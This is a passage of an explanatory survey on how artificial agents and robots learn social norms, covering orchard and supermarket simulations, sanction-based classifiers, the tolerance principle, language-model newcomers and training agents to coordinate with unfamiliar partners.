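Here *T* is the probability that the action leads to state *s*′, *V*(*s*′) is the value of the best action available from there, and *γ* = 0.9 is the weight on later rewards. Most of the time the agent collects apples while respecting prohibitions. When something triggers an obligation, it switches to a second mode and heads for the goal as directly as it can. It handles multiple obligations in the order they arose. It does not prepare for obligations in advance, so a cleaner may be at the far end of the orchard when the river passes 30 per cent.

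### Four experiments

All the evidence for the method comes from simulation, with 13 runs for each condition.

The first experiment put one learner among three experienced agents for 300 steps. The experienced agents practised up to five norms, including the prohibition on a neighbour's apples, the cleaner's duty to clean and the farmer's duty to pay a cleaner in apples. The learner considered 68 candidate norms, which the researchers generated by combining a few conditions and thresholds. It learned most of the practised norms in those 300 steps, whereas reinforcement learning without an explicit model of norms had needed millions of steps in earlier work. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because its learner started with the terms needed to express the norms and a working model of its world.

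The farmer's duty to pay was the exception, with an average belief of only 0.4 at the end. To pay, a farmer had to chase a moving cleaner, and often failed. The learner counted these failures as evidence that there was no such duty.

In the second experiment, the experienced agents practised either all five norms or none. With norms, the group collected more apples and few orchards dried out. The cleaning duties helped a lot, but the prohibitions on eating apples where few were left had little effect, perhaps because the apples saved for later roughly equalled those the agents gave up. The researchers had picked the norms, so the result is better evidence about those norms than about learning.

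The third experiment tested whether norms outlive the agents who practise them. Six agents, two in each role, lived for a fixed number of steps, and a newcomer with no knowledge of the norms replaced each one that died. The process started with three experienced agents. The prohibition on eating too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations did not reliably survive even with lives of 600 steps, and the groups eventually forgot all of them. A young cleaner had only one other agent from which to learn the duties of cleaners. Sampling made those duties harder to learn, because an agent on its way to the river redrew its norms every ten steps. If the new set didn't include the cleaning duty, the agent turned back, and its apprentice saw it fail to clean.

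In the last experiment, three learners started with no norms, yet their beliefs converged. One agent tried out a norm, and the others saw behaviour that fitted it. They came to believe the norm and comply with it, which gave the first agent more evidence. No agent needed to punish another. But many of the norms that emerged were useless. In nearly half of the runs, the agents ended up believing that nobody may move while facing east. A useful norm, that egalitarians should clean the river when it is more than 30 per cent polluted, appeared in about six runs out of ten. A ban on moving when the river is more than 55 per cent polluted appeared exactly as often.

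Oldenburg and Tan attribute the useless norms to their agents' built-in preference for complying with whatever they believe the norm to be, regardless of its purpose. They expect better norms from agents that choose strategically which ones to follow. The experiments also left out sanctions, which would give a learner a second kind of evidence about the norms.

### Why the learner finds norms that nobody follows

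The first experiment also measured the learner's recall and precision. Recall is the share of practised norms that the learner came to believe with a probability of at least 0.95. Precision is the share of the learner's believed norms that someone practised.

| Norms practised | Recall after 300 steps | Precision after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.18 |
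| 4 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.32 |

With five practised norms, a recall of 0.83 means the learner found about four of them. A precision of 0.32 means it inferred roughly 13 norms in all, so about nine were false. The same calculation gives around nine to twelve false norms in every row, which suggests that most of them have little to do with how many norms the group practises. Watching for longer didn't improve precision. With five norms, it fell from 0.47 after a quarter of the time to 0.32 at the end, while recall rose from 0.25 to 0.83.

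Learners can infer false norms from what Oldenburg and Tan call "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". The cleaners kept the river from getting very dirty, so no agent ever moved while it was more than 55 per cent polluted. The learner concluded that moving in those conditions was forbidden. An agent that believed this would stand still when the river most needed cleaning.

The other source is overlap between the candidates. The list contains seven versions of the cleaner's duty, with thresholds from 30 to 60 per cent pollution. A cleaner who starts at 30 per cent also complies with the other six. Ideally, a learner that had accepted the 30 per cent version would stop counting this behaviour as evidence for the rest, because the accepted norm already explains it. Statisticians call this explaining away. Oldenburg and Tan's learner cannot do it, because it updates each norm as if no other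 norm existed.

The apple example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose there are two candidate norms, one against picking a neighbour's apples and one against picking apples where few are left, and all five observations come from sparse orchards, where both norms predict the same behaviour. Updating the norms separately gives each a probability of 0.94. Considering the four combinations together (neither norm, only the first, only the second, or both) gives a probability of 0.97 that at least one norm exists, but only 0.50 for each. The learner would then have strong evidence of some rule about apples, but would need to observe a fuller orchard to find out which.

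Oldenburg and Tan chose the approximation because updating all 68 candidates jointly would take too much computing. They suggest first inferring beliefs about individual norms and then combining these into beliefs about whole sets of norms. They also suggest using large language models to judge whether behaviour complies with a norm written in plain English, or to supply better starting probabilities. Most people would give "nobody may move while facing east" a probability far below 0.05 before seeing anyone move. A language model with this kind of common sense could remove many of the less plausible candidates, but it would also introduce its own assumptions about what is normal.

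### Telling a robot what belongs to whom

A person can often explain in one sentence what an observer would need many examples to work out. In *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2018) built a system that learns from such instructions, and ran it in simulation and on Baxter, a two-armed robot. In one scene, the robot is about to throw away an object when a researcher tells it to stop. When a second researcher later asks it to throw away the same object, the robot refuses.

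A short correction can teach a robot several things at once. If a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and is told "Don't, that's Casey's!", it can learn that the mug belongs to Casey, that it should not pick up this mug, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. The system stores these separately, as a probability that each person owns each object, a list of permissions for particular objects, and a set of general rules such as "do not throw away anything that someone owns". It assumes that an action is allowed unless a rule forbids it.

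When the robot is not allowed to do something to an object, it looks for a general rule that covers the case. It starts with the broadest rule, such as "throw nothing away", and adds conditions until the rule no longer covers objects that it was allowed to throw away. If it later learns of an exception, such as a pencil that Blake doesn't mind losing, it narrows the rule to exclude it. The robot may also narrow a rule that someone states outright to fit what it has already seen, because a person who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean only "while I'm using it". It does not broaden the rule to cover everybody's belongings, because a speaker who meant that would have said so.

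The robot also reasons backwards from rules to owners, using Bayes' rule:

*P*(owned | forbidden) = *P*(forbidden | owned) × *P*(owned) / *P*(forbidden)

Suppose a robot's only rule is not to throw away anything that someone owns, and it estimates a 0.3 chance that a mug is Casey's and, independently, a 0.2 chance that it is Blake's. Throwing the mug away is then forbidden with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44. If someone stops the robot from throwing it away, the chance that the mug is Casey's rises to 0.3 / 0.44 ≈ 0.68, and the chance that it is Blake's rises to 0.2 / 0.44 ≈ 0.45. These can add up to more than 1 because Casey and Blake may own the mug together.

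This inference is reliable only if the list of rules includes the right one. If Casey were the only person the robot knew, a single correction would make it certain that the mug was hers, even if the speaker had stopped it because the bin was full. The orchard learner makes the same mistake when it has no better explanation for what it sees. But the people correcting the robot can tell it their reason.

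### Treating every demonstration as a duty

The orchard learner treats each norm as unlikely until the evidence builds up. *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper by Scheutz and Little, describes an agent that instead starts by treating whatever it sees a well-behaved demonstrator do as obligatory and everything else as forbidden. ("Deontic" refers to the logic of duty and permission.) If another demonstration shows a different action in the same situation, neither can be obligatory, so the agent reclassifies both as permitted. It then uses reinforcement learning to choose among the permitted actions.

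They tested this in a simulated supermarket where shoppers fetch a basket, collect food, pay and leave. Automatic monitors check for twelve kinds of violation, such as shoplifting, leaving a cart unattended and standing too close to another shopper. The agent studied 1,000 demonstrations of finding the baskets. It found an obligatory action for 278 of the 349 squares where it had a decision to make, which left it little to learn. It reached the baskets nearly every time from the start of its training, while an ordinary learner took around 1,500 rounds to become reliable. On the full shopping trip, an ordinary learner could commit more than 50 violations in one early round.

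Scheutz and Little's agent broke no norms, but it had no opportunity to, because the demonstrations contained no violations, the agent could do only what they showed, and every action had its intended result. The demonstrators were trained agents, not people. They had lost 50 points for each violation the monitors reported, so the norms originally came from the programmers.

Most of the 278 "obligations" are not norms in the ordinary sense. Scheutz and Little acknowledge that a shopper who turns left at the milk may just be taking the shortest route. A second step gets closer to real norms. The agent compares two complete shopping trips and checks what changed at the places both shoppers visited. Both picked up a basket at one place, put food in it at another, and paid at a third. The agent concludes that a shopper must get a basket, pick up items, pay and leave, in that order, whatever the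 route. It can also give "I had to pay before leaving" as a reason for its actions, which an agent that only copied the shoppers' moves could not do.

The three methods differ most in how they handle an example that doesn't fit:

| | Evidence | Starting assumption | Effect of one contrary example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldenburg and Tan | Watching others pursue their own goals | Each norm is unlikely | Belief falls but can recover |
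| Tan and colleagues | Instructions and corrections | Anything not forbidden is allowed | The rule gets narrower |
| Scheutz and Little | Demonstrations without violations | What demonstrators do is required, and the rest is forbidden | Both actions become permitted |

In the supermarket method, one shoplifter among a thousand honest shoppers would lead the method to treat leaving without paying as permissible, and adding more honest shoppers would never reverse that. Somebody has to vet the demonstrators, but a robot that learns by watching a care home or a street has nobody to do this. The method also fails if someone bumps the agent into a square that no demonstrator visited, because the agent treats being there as forbidden and has no guidance for getting out. Scheutz and Little suggest that the general norms, or a model with common-sense knowledge, could guide it back.

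### When do people treat a pattern as a rule?

People also have to decide how many exceptions a rule can survive, and a formula from the study of language may describe how they do it. The linguist Charles Yang developed the tolerance principle to explain how children learn rules such as adding "-ed" for the past tense, even though they keep hearing "went" and "ran". Yang, in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, states it as follows. A learner who knows *N* items to which a rule could apply will adopt the rule if the number of exceptions, *e*, satisfies

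*e* ≤ *N* / ln *N*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For *N* = 12, the limit is 12 / 2.48 ≈ 4.8, so the rule survives four exceptions but not five. For *N* = 100 it survives 21. The tolerated share shrinks as *N* grows, from 40 per cent of 10 items to 14.4 per cent of 1,000. In a large collection of speech to children, 127 of the 1,022 verbs in the past tense were irregular. The limit is 147, so "-ed" passes.

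Yang derives the limit from how long it takes to find a word in memory. A speaker could store all *N* words in a list, most common first, and search it from the top. Or the speaker could store only the exceptions, check those first, and apply the rule if the word isn't among them. Yang assumes that the second most common word is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. Finding a word in a full list of 100 then takes 19.3 steps on average. Using a rule takes 9.3 steps if it has 10 exceptions but 27.7 if it has 40, so only the rule with 10 is worth having. The formula approximates the number of exceptions at which the two methods take equally long.

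In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning*, Friedman, Harnad and Shi (2026) report Yang's claim that the Tolerance Principle applies to any learning in which a rule must be generalized despite possible exceptions. They also stress that the principle makes learning sudden, since a rule is either in force or not.

In 2026, Douglas Guilbeault, Spencer Caplan and Yang applied the formula to social conventions. According to Penn Today's *The math of fitting in*, they wanted to improve on two theories, one that people copy whomever they met last and the other that people go with whatever is most common. The main data came from earlier experiments with 264 people in networks of 24, 48 or 96. In each round, randomly paired players each typed a name for a photograph of an unfamiliar face. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. After 20 to 30 rounds, one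 name usually dominated the whole network.

The researchers reconstructed what each player had seen and used this to predict the player's next choice. According to *How People Learn Social Norms*, a summary of the study, they assumed that players remember their last 12 encounters and settle on a name once it appears in at least 8 of them, the limit of four exceptions worked out above. Until then, players choose each name about as often as they have seen it. Once players' memories were full, this model predicted 87.9 per cent of their choices, compared with 81.1 per cent for the copying model. The model in which players always pick the most common name did worse than both. When the leading name filled 48 per cent of a player's memory, the player chose it only about 61 per cent of the time.

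The threshold may also explain how a minority overturns a convention. In earlier experiments, planted participants who all pushed a new name succeeded once they made up about a quarter of the network. The threshold model predicted a similar figure, while the copying model predicted that 10 per cent would be enough. A rough calculation shows why a threshold has this effect. If a quarter of a player's partners push the new name, the player meets three of them in 12 rounds on average, too few to cross the threshold. But the player has about a 16 per cent chance of meeting five or more, and then starts to waver and adds to the confusion others see. If only a tenth of partners push the new name, that chance is 0.4 per cent.

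A name for a face is a convention, and nobody thinks worse of a player who types a different one, so the experiments don't show that people adopt norms with moral weight in the same way. Neuroscience News' *Mathematical Rule for How Social Norms Click* reports that the researchers have yet to study settings in which identity, status and power matter. Even for language, the formula has failed at least one test. In the experiment behind *Linguistic Rule Generalisation Creates the Same Distributional Structure That Feeds It*, some people learned 12 words, eight of which took one ending and four another. The formula predicts that they would extend only the first ending to new words, but this did not match what they did.

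If people do tolerate this many exceptions, a machine that learns from them must allow for them too. Suppose the orchard learner sees eight agents leave a neighbour's apples and four agents take them. With the earlier probabilities of 0.95 and 0.3, its belief in the norm drops from 0.05 to about 0.01, because it expects nearly perfect compliance. If it expected people who accept the norm to comply only 70 per cent of the time, the same 12 observations would raise its belief to about 0.61. The result depends on how often the learner expects people to break their own rules, and Oldenburg and Tan's agents cannot learn that from the group.

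## How can norms emerge from approval and punishment?

An agent in Oldenburg and Tan's orchard could see its neighbours leave the apples alone, but not whether the neighbours would mind if it took one. In a care home, people show whether they mind something by scowling or saying thank you. Sanctions can also create a new norm if each member of a group punishes what the others seem to punish.

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues built agents that work this way and tested them in simulated games. Their paper, *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021), appeared in the journal *Collective Intelligence* in 2023. In their Classifier Norm Model, each agent uses a public record of sanctions to train a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into approved and disapproved. The agent gets a small extra reward for punishing in line with the classifier.

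### Learning what the group punishes

Agents in these games can zap each other with a short-range beam. Whenever one agent has another in range, it has a "sanctioning opportunity", in which zapping counts as disapproval and not zapping counts as approval. The public record stores each choice and the image the agent saw just before making it. One image is enough because agents change colour to show what they have recently done. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a child who has stolen a cookie and still has chocolate on its face.

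The classifier is a neural network that takes such an image, *c*, and gives a probability of disapproval, Ψ(*c*). Let *z* be 1 if the agent zapped and 0 if it didn't. Over *M* opportunities, training adjusts the network to reduce the loss

*L* = (1/*M*) Σ [−*z* log Ψ(*c*) − (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*))].

Confident mistakes cost the most. If the classifier gives 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when a zap follows and 2.30 when none does.

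Zaps are rare, so a classifier could achieve a low loss by predicting approval every time. To prevent this, the researchers sampled 32 zaps and 1,024 opportunities without a zap, and gave the two samples equal weight. Suppose agents zap grey agents at 4 per cent of opportunities and red agents at 1 per cent, and meet both equally often. With the plain loss formula, a perfect classifier would put the probability of disapproval at 0.04 for grey and 0.01 for red. With equal weights, it would give about 0.62 and 0.28, and so classify being grey as disapproved, even though agents don't zap grey agents at 96 per cent of opportunities. This may help explain how a slight early tendency can grow into a norm.

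The extra reward depends on the agent's choice and its own classifier:

| | Classifier gives 0.5 or more | Classifier gives less than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent zaps** | +*α* | −*β* |
| **Agent holds fire** | 0 | 0 |

In the main experiments, the penalty *β* was twice the reward *α*.

### One encounter with a free-rider

In the first game, Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents eat red, green and blue berries. They can also replant a berry in another colour, and berries grow back faster when more of the field shares their colour. Planting earns nothing, so each agent would rather eat and leave the planting to others. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey again when it eats, so a grey agent is usually a free-rider.

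Suppose a red agent meets a grey one, and its classifier outputs 0.62. Zapping earns the red agent *α* = 0.2. Eating a berry earns at least 1, and an agent cannot do both in one step, so it may eat first if a berry is within reach. Otherwise, it has a reason to zap. The zap freezes the grey agent for 25 steps, so it cannot eat, and leaves a mark that fades after 50 steps. A second zap before the mark fades takes 10 points from the grey agent and removes it from the game for another 25 steps. After many such encounters, the free-rider's policy shifts towards planting, because coloured agents get zapped less. Each zap also enters the public record and makes every agent's classifier a little more likely to disapprove of grey.

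If the other agent had been red, the classifier's output would have been 0.28, and zapping would have brought a penalty of 0.4. Agents are never penalized for holding fire, so they don't have to punish anyone.

The extra reward solves the problem Ana and Ben had with the boxes in their corridor, where each would have preferred that someone else do the reproaching. The researchers build the motive to disapprove into their agents by assumption, citing evidence that people are intrinsically motivated to disapprove of what their group disapproves of.

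### What improved, and what it depended on

Vinitsky and colleagues ran Allelopathic Harvest 20 times. When agents had the classifier and its reward, the most common colour grew to more than half of the berries on average. These groups also collected more reward than groups of ordinary reinforcement learners, even after subtracting the reward lost to punishment. The number of zaps was about the same in both, so the gain must have come from a change in when agents zapped. Agents that free-rode or planted a minority colour became more likely to be zapped than agents that planted the dominant one.

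The second game, Clean Up with Startup Problem, has two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster if the group cleans up mainly one kind, and a group that cleans both equally gains nothing. Agents therefore have to agree on which kind to clean and get enough of the group to do it. In 10 runs, groups with the classifier concentrated on one kind. They earned more than ordinary learners and zapped more often.

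The researchers then changed parts of the method in the second game and ran each version ten times. When each agent learned only from sanctions it had seen firsthand, groups still did better than ordinary learners but worse than groups with public sanctions. Each classifier had fewer examples, which probably made the norm harder to learn.

When the classifier stopped training mattered more. The researchers normally stopped training it after 50 million steps in this game and 100 million in Allelopathic Harvest. When they let training continue, the group's reward rose sharply and then fell. They suggest that the classifier may learn to recommend zapping cooperative agents, because agents that are still exploring sometimes do this by chance. Or, once a norm succeeds and nobody free-rides, the classifier may forget what it learned because it gets no new examples of free-riders being punished.

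A frozen classifier cannot learn a new norm. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* (2023) warns that robots that fail to keep up with change may perpetuate norms that people have recently dropped. Somebody also has to decide when to freeze the classifier. The researchers did so when its accuracy passed 90 per cent, but a hospital's norms are never final.

### Why some groups settled on blue

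In Allelopathic Harvest, half of the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for a green berry and 1 for any other. No agent prefers blue, yet some groups ended up planting mostly blue.

Any single colour is better than a mixture, because a berry's growth rate is proportional to the number of berries that share its colour. By that rule, a field of one colour grows three times as many berries as an even mixture of three. If everyone eats equally, and the mixture's harvest counts as 1, the totals are roughly:

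| Field | Harvest | Group's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Even mixture | 1 | At most 1.7 |
| All blue | 3 | 3 |
| All red or all green | 3 | 4.5 |

If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and punish free-riders, the classifiers learn to approve of blue. An agent that then plants a single red berry gains little, because the berry hardly ever grows back, and the agent turns red and risks being zapped. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect, in which the group magnifies weak patterns in its initially random behaviour, whether or not those patterns are good for it. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* similarly conjectures that every sanction steers people towards the norm and so reinforces it. Vinitsky and colleagues concede that in some games their method might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms.

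A designer could try to prevent such outcomes by giving agents a standard of fairness. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) does this with RAWL·E, which uses the philosopher John Rawls's maximin principle of favouring whatever makes the worst-off as well off as possible. A RAWL·E agent sanctions itself. It gains 0.4 for an action that improves the lowest level of well-being in the group, and loses 0.4 if it could have taken such an action but didn't.

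The simulation has four agents that gather, eat and throw berries. In one version, each agent can harvest only its own allotment, and some allotments grow more than others. Agents in the comparison group also earned 0.5 for throwing a berry to somebody. To keep the comparison fair, RAWL·E agents earned less than they did for finding and eating berries. The results over 2,000 episodes were:

| Average per episode | Comparison group | RAWL·E |
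|---|---|---|
| Inequality of well-being (0 is perfect equality) | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Lowest well-being | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Berries eaten | 18.94 | 20.60 |
| Steps survived, out of 50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The difference in berries eaten was not statistically significant, and the difference in survival was tiny. RAWL·E agents also more often followed norms such as throwing a berry when they were healthy and a neighbour was doing badly. A behaviour counted as a norm once 90 per cent of the agents had adopted it, even if no agent expected or demanded it of another.

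RAWL·E agents can see everyone's well-being, which a robot in a care home could only estimate. Maximin also wouldn't necessarily move a group away from blue berries. In an all-red field, the agents that prefer green get 1 point per berry, the same as everyone gets in an all-blue field. Because the worst-off do equally badly in both, maximin gives no reason to switch, even though red would make half the group better off and nobody worse off.

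### How a pointless rule can help

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found a case in which adding a rule against something harmless made a group of simulated agents better off for a while, even though complying with such a rule and punishing violators takes effort (*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*).

Each population had 12 agents, eight of which foraged together at a time. A berry was worth 4 points, but one kind was poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent ate a poisonous berry, the berries it ate were worth only 1 point each. By then the agent had usually eaten many other berries, so it could hardly learn which one had poisoned it.

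A rule against the poisonous berry shortens this delay. When an agent ate the berry, the others immediately saw it change colour, but it could not see the change itself. An agent that zapped another lost 20 points and took 35 from the target. If the target was marked by the colour change, the punisher received those 35 points, for a net gain of 15, while the group lost 20 overall. Köster and colleagues compared populations with no rules, with only the rule against poison, and with both that rule and one against a harmless berry. They trained 15 populations under each of the two sets of rules.

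Without rules, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With the rule against it, they did, and the group earned more despite the losses from punishment. Adding the pointless rule raised earnings further midway through training. When the researchers divided training into ten periods, the advantage was clear in the fourth and fifth and weaker in the sixth.

This happens because agents have to learn to punish before they can learn to comply. They first stopped zapping innocent agents, then got better at catching marked ones, and only then began to avoid forbidden berries. Catching offenders is the same skill under any rule, but agents have to learn to avoid each berry separately. With two forbidden berries, the agents had more offenders to practise on, so punishment became reliable sooner and the poisonous berry became easier to avoid. Late in training, agents with two rules ate fewer forbidden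 berries in total than agents with one, although there were twice as many around.

Among populations with the same rules, those that punished more early on spent less time poisoned later. The correlation was strong with one rule (−0.79), but weaker and not statistically significant with two (−0.39). Populations differ in many ways, so the researchers tested individual agents in an empty room with a single berry or a single marked agent. Agents trained with both rules were quicker to zap the marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poison.

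This result doesn't show that human societies have pointless rules because such rules help people practise enforcing rules. The researchers wrote the rules, marked the offenders and rewarded the punishers generously. A group that already enforces its rules well would gain less from the practice and would still bear the burden of the pointless rules.

### If people did the sanctioning

No people took part in these simulations, but Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that people could sanction machines through the same channel that machines use among themselves. People cannot publish their rewards from moment to moment, but they can show disapproval by honking. Drivers and self-driving cars could honk at each other, and dashboard cameras could add each honk and the scene that preceded it to a shared database. A car that arrived in a new city could then learn from the database how people drive there.

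A honk can also be a warning. The researchers think context usually makes the meaning clear, and that a driver can add a rude gesture to remove doubt. But their classifier counts every zap as disapproval, including zaps that agents use to drive competitors away from a berry. People seem to respond better when the message is explicit. *Punish and Voice* (2013), which combined a laboratory experiment with simulations, found that punishment increased cooperation when it came with a signal of the norm. A machine might likewise learn more from being told "you cut me off" than from a honk.

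Silence is harder to interpret. The model counts every moment in which a driver within earshot doesn't honk as approval, but real drivers may not have noticed the behaviour, or may be too polite or afraid to react. This might do little harm if everyone were equally reluctant to honk, because the classifier compares how often people punish different kinds of behaviour, but selective reluctance is worse. For example, if nurses rarely criticise senior doctors, a robot that learns from their reproaches will learn that senior doctors may block the corridor, and more data of the same kind will reinforce the error.

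People also have unequal power, while every agent in the games has the same beam. A manager's reproach can get somebody fired, while a patient's may only embarrass them for a moment. A shared database would create another inequality, because a driver who honks forty times a day would supply forty times as many examples as one who honks once. A large fleet of cars that honk in line with their own classifiers could soon outnumber the people, and the classifiers would then learn mostly from one another.

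*Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* (2026) notes that rules about how to punish, which it calls metanorms, also vary substantially across societies. A self-driving car could therefore learn correctly what annoys drivers in a city and still be wrong to honk at someone who does it.

The amount of data required may be the largest practical obstacle. With 16 agents, a single batch of training data could contain up to 1,600 sanctioning opportunities, and the classifier in Allelopathic Harvest kept learning for 100 million steps. At one step per second, that would take more than three years without a break. A machine working with people would have to learn from far fewer reproaches.

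### Newcomers built on language models

Large language models might need fewer examples because they have already learned a lot about people from text. Sarkar, Blair and colleagues (2024) also object in *Normative Modules* that sanctions in real life are often private and therefore scarce. In many groups, though, a newcomer can learn a lot by working out whose judgments the group accepts.

A newcomer that runs on GPT-4 joins a simulated farming village called Skymeadow and is told to be a good citizen. One or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should harvest, and villagers criticise those who harvest the wrong one. Before acting, the newcomer predicts whether the village would criticise an action and whether each chieftain would. It then gives more weight to chieftains whose judgements match the village's. For example, if every mismatch halves a chieftain's weight, three mismatches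 reduce it to an eighth.

In one experiment, the villagers ignored the only chieftain and criticised anyone who obeyed. The newcomer with the module often obeyed anyway when there was one villager, but almost never when there were five. Without the module, the same model kept obeying. In the other experiment, the villagers followed one of several chieftains, and the newcomer with the module made the right choice at least 90 per cent of the time. The evidence is thin because each condition had three trials and the villagers followed fixed scripts. The researchers told the newcomer that the village did better if everyone harvested the same fruit but did not simulate that benefit, so the experiments cannot show that the village gained anything.

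Language-model agents can also do the punishing, with mixed results. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) reviews a 2025 study by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of 12 agents decided how much to give each other and could give up resources to punish others. Claude agents punished sparingly and did somewhat better as a result, while Gemini agents punished too much and lost resources. In a 2024 study by Horiguchi and colleagues, agents came to punish those who failed to punish cheats. But when the researchers made the agents very bold and vengeful, nearly all of them cheated in two of ten runs, and those who punished cheating were punished by the others, apparently because the others saw this as disrupting order.

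Newcomers find it harder to learn from sanctions when nobody explains them. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model difficult exam questions. This newcomer could consult two other agents, but only if it followed a hidden rule, such as including a certain symbol in its messages. If it broke the rule, the agents replied "No response." The newcomer could not learn such rules from a memory of earlier conversations alone, even with a much stronger model. A separate module that edited its messages to fit the group's norms helped, but how much depended heavily on the rule and the model.

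The researchers then gave the other agents personal habits unrelated to the rule, and the newcomer copied these along with the rule. In one case, the rule was to use a single symbol, but the newcomer concluded that it also needed the word "side", the made-up word "velmish" and a second symbol. Modules that tracked which messages had received no response copied somewhat less.

Children also copy pointless actions, but they copy fewer when doing so has a downside. To test whether the models would do the same, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and introduced habits that used up many of those words, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomer did not become more selective. Even with the strongest model in the module, the newcomer's accuracy and compliance with the real rule both fell by more than half. The researchers argue that agents need to determine whether the group would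 still have objected without a particular behaviour. An agent that can act could test this by dropping one habit at a time.

Clear public sanctions do not solve the problem either. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a newcomer among 5 to 9 other agents in a simulated café, shop or post office with an arbitrary rule, such as queuing in a zigzag. A red X appears on anyone who breaks the rule. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new tasks without any violations. The best of seven language models succeeded 55.3 per cent of the time. The seven included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both of which now have successors.

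The models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves, but learned little from sanctions on others, which are the main source of evidence in the Classifier Norm Model. Further training hardly improved this. Li and colleagues also recruited 50 people as newcomers to check that the tasks were solvable. They reported the best result for each norm, so the results don't show how well people typically do. Scripted agents played everyone else, so the people in this experiment received sanctions but never gave any.

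## How do a person and a machine form shared habits by working together?

Two partners can settle into a habit without anyone else approving or punishing what they do. Ana and Ben did this when they worked out who steps into the doorway as the trolley comes through. Agents that train together also form such habits, but the habits often fail as soon as one agent gets a new partner.

### Why trained partners fail with strangers

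Suppose a developer trains two agents together on the corridor game, in which matching choices score 1 and mismatched ones score 0. Early on, the agents may lean slightly towards one side by chance, and training then reinforces this tendency until they match every time. A second pair trained in the same way is as likely to settle on the other side as on the same one. If an agent from the first pair then plays with one from the second, they score 0.5 on average, although nothing went wrong in either training run.

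Most tasks involve many such choices. Two strangers who had to match on three independent two-way choices would succeed only one time in eight. Some private conventions have nothing to do with the task. In a shared kitchen, one agent might learn to step back twice before fetching the onions, and its partner might learn to fetch lettuce whenever this happens. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) calls these signaling conventions. In its simulated kitchen, agents that had learned together succeeded every time with their own partners, but only 18.75 per cent of the time with agents from other training runs. Some of these strangers had settled on different recipes, but even those with the same recipe often failed together.

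An agent could try to adapt to each newcomer. But people adapt too, and two partners who both adapt can get in each other's way, like two people in a corridor who keep dodging in the same direction. Suppose each partner starts with its own habit, and the two habits match half the time. After that, each partner either sticks to its habit or copies what the other did in the previous round. Their average scores over ten rounds are:

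| | Partner sticks to its habit | Partner copies |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent sticks to its habit** | 5 | 9.5 |
| **Agent copies** | 9.5 | 5 |

If one partner keeps choosing the same side and the other copies that partner's last choice, they can mismatch only in the first round. If both copy each other's last choice and start out mismatched, they swap sides every round and never match. So the partners have to settle who leads and who follows, as well as which side to choose.

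### Practising with varied partners

Much of this research uses a two-player version of Overcooked, a video game about cooks who share a kitchen. Micah Carroll and colleagues used it in a 2019 study of coordination between people and AI, and Biswas and colleagues describe it as a standard benchmark. Since 2019, many researchers have tried to prepare agents to work with unfamiliar partners by training them with more varied ones. One method, Fictitious Co-Play, pairs the agent with fully trained self-play agents and with earlier versions of them saved during training, so it trains with both skilled and unskilled partners. Other methods train the partners to behave differently from one another.

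Training with varied partners helps, but an agent can cope with the variety by ignoring who its partner is and behaving in a way that works passably with everyone. The training partners are also usually fixed, so they don't adjust to the agent as people would. In Biswas and colleagues' kitchen task, agents trained with fixed partners using existing methods succeeded about 95 per cent of the time with such partners, but only 35 to 56 per cent of the time with partners that adapted.

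In 2022, Robert Loftin and Frans Oliehoek showed that no learning algorithm can guarantee cooperation with every possible adaptive partner in repeated coordination games. They suggested a hierarchy in which each agent reasons about partners one level below it. NestRL is a training method based on this idea.

### Training one level at a time

In the NestRL kitchen, two cooks have 40 steps to make any one of three salads. They stand on opposite sides of a divider, and each salad needs one ingredient from each side. They chop the ingredients and put them on a shared plate, and the cook on the right delivers it. They cannot send messages, but they play five episodes in a row with the same partner, which gives them a chance to form a habit.

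The training has three levels:

- Level-0 cooks are hand-written programs. Each makes one particular salad, whatever its partner does.
- Level-1 agents learn by working with the level-0 cooks, without knowing in advance which one they have been paired with.
- The level-2 agent, which is the finished product, learns by working with ten level-1 agents, again without knowing which one it has.

At each level, the partners from the level below are frozen, meaning their policies no longer change. A frozen level-1 agent still adapts during play because its policy takes account of what its partner has done so far.

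Freezing one partner discourages private signals because both partners must be learning for a new signal to form. Stepping back twice before fetching the onions, for example, is useful only if the partner learns to respond. A frozen partner that doesn't already respond never will, so the extra steps waste time and training tends to remove them.

Biswas and colleagues turn this reasoning into a proof. The level-0 programs contain no private signals, so an agent that does as well as possible with all of them cannot depend on such signals. The same then holds for an agent that does as well as possible with level-1 partners, and so on at each higher level. The proof assumes that a single policy can do as well as possible with every partner, and that training finds it. In practice, training only came close, since level-1 agents sometimes failed even with the fixed cooks. The proof also defines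 a signaling convention narrowly, as one that is incompatible with every other solution to the game, so an agent could still pick up an odd habit that only makes it harder to work with.

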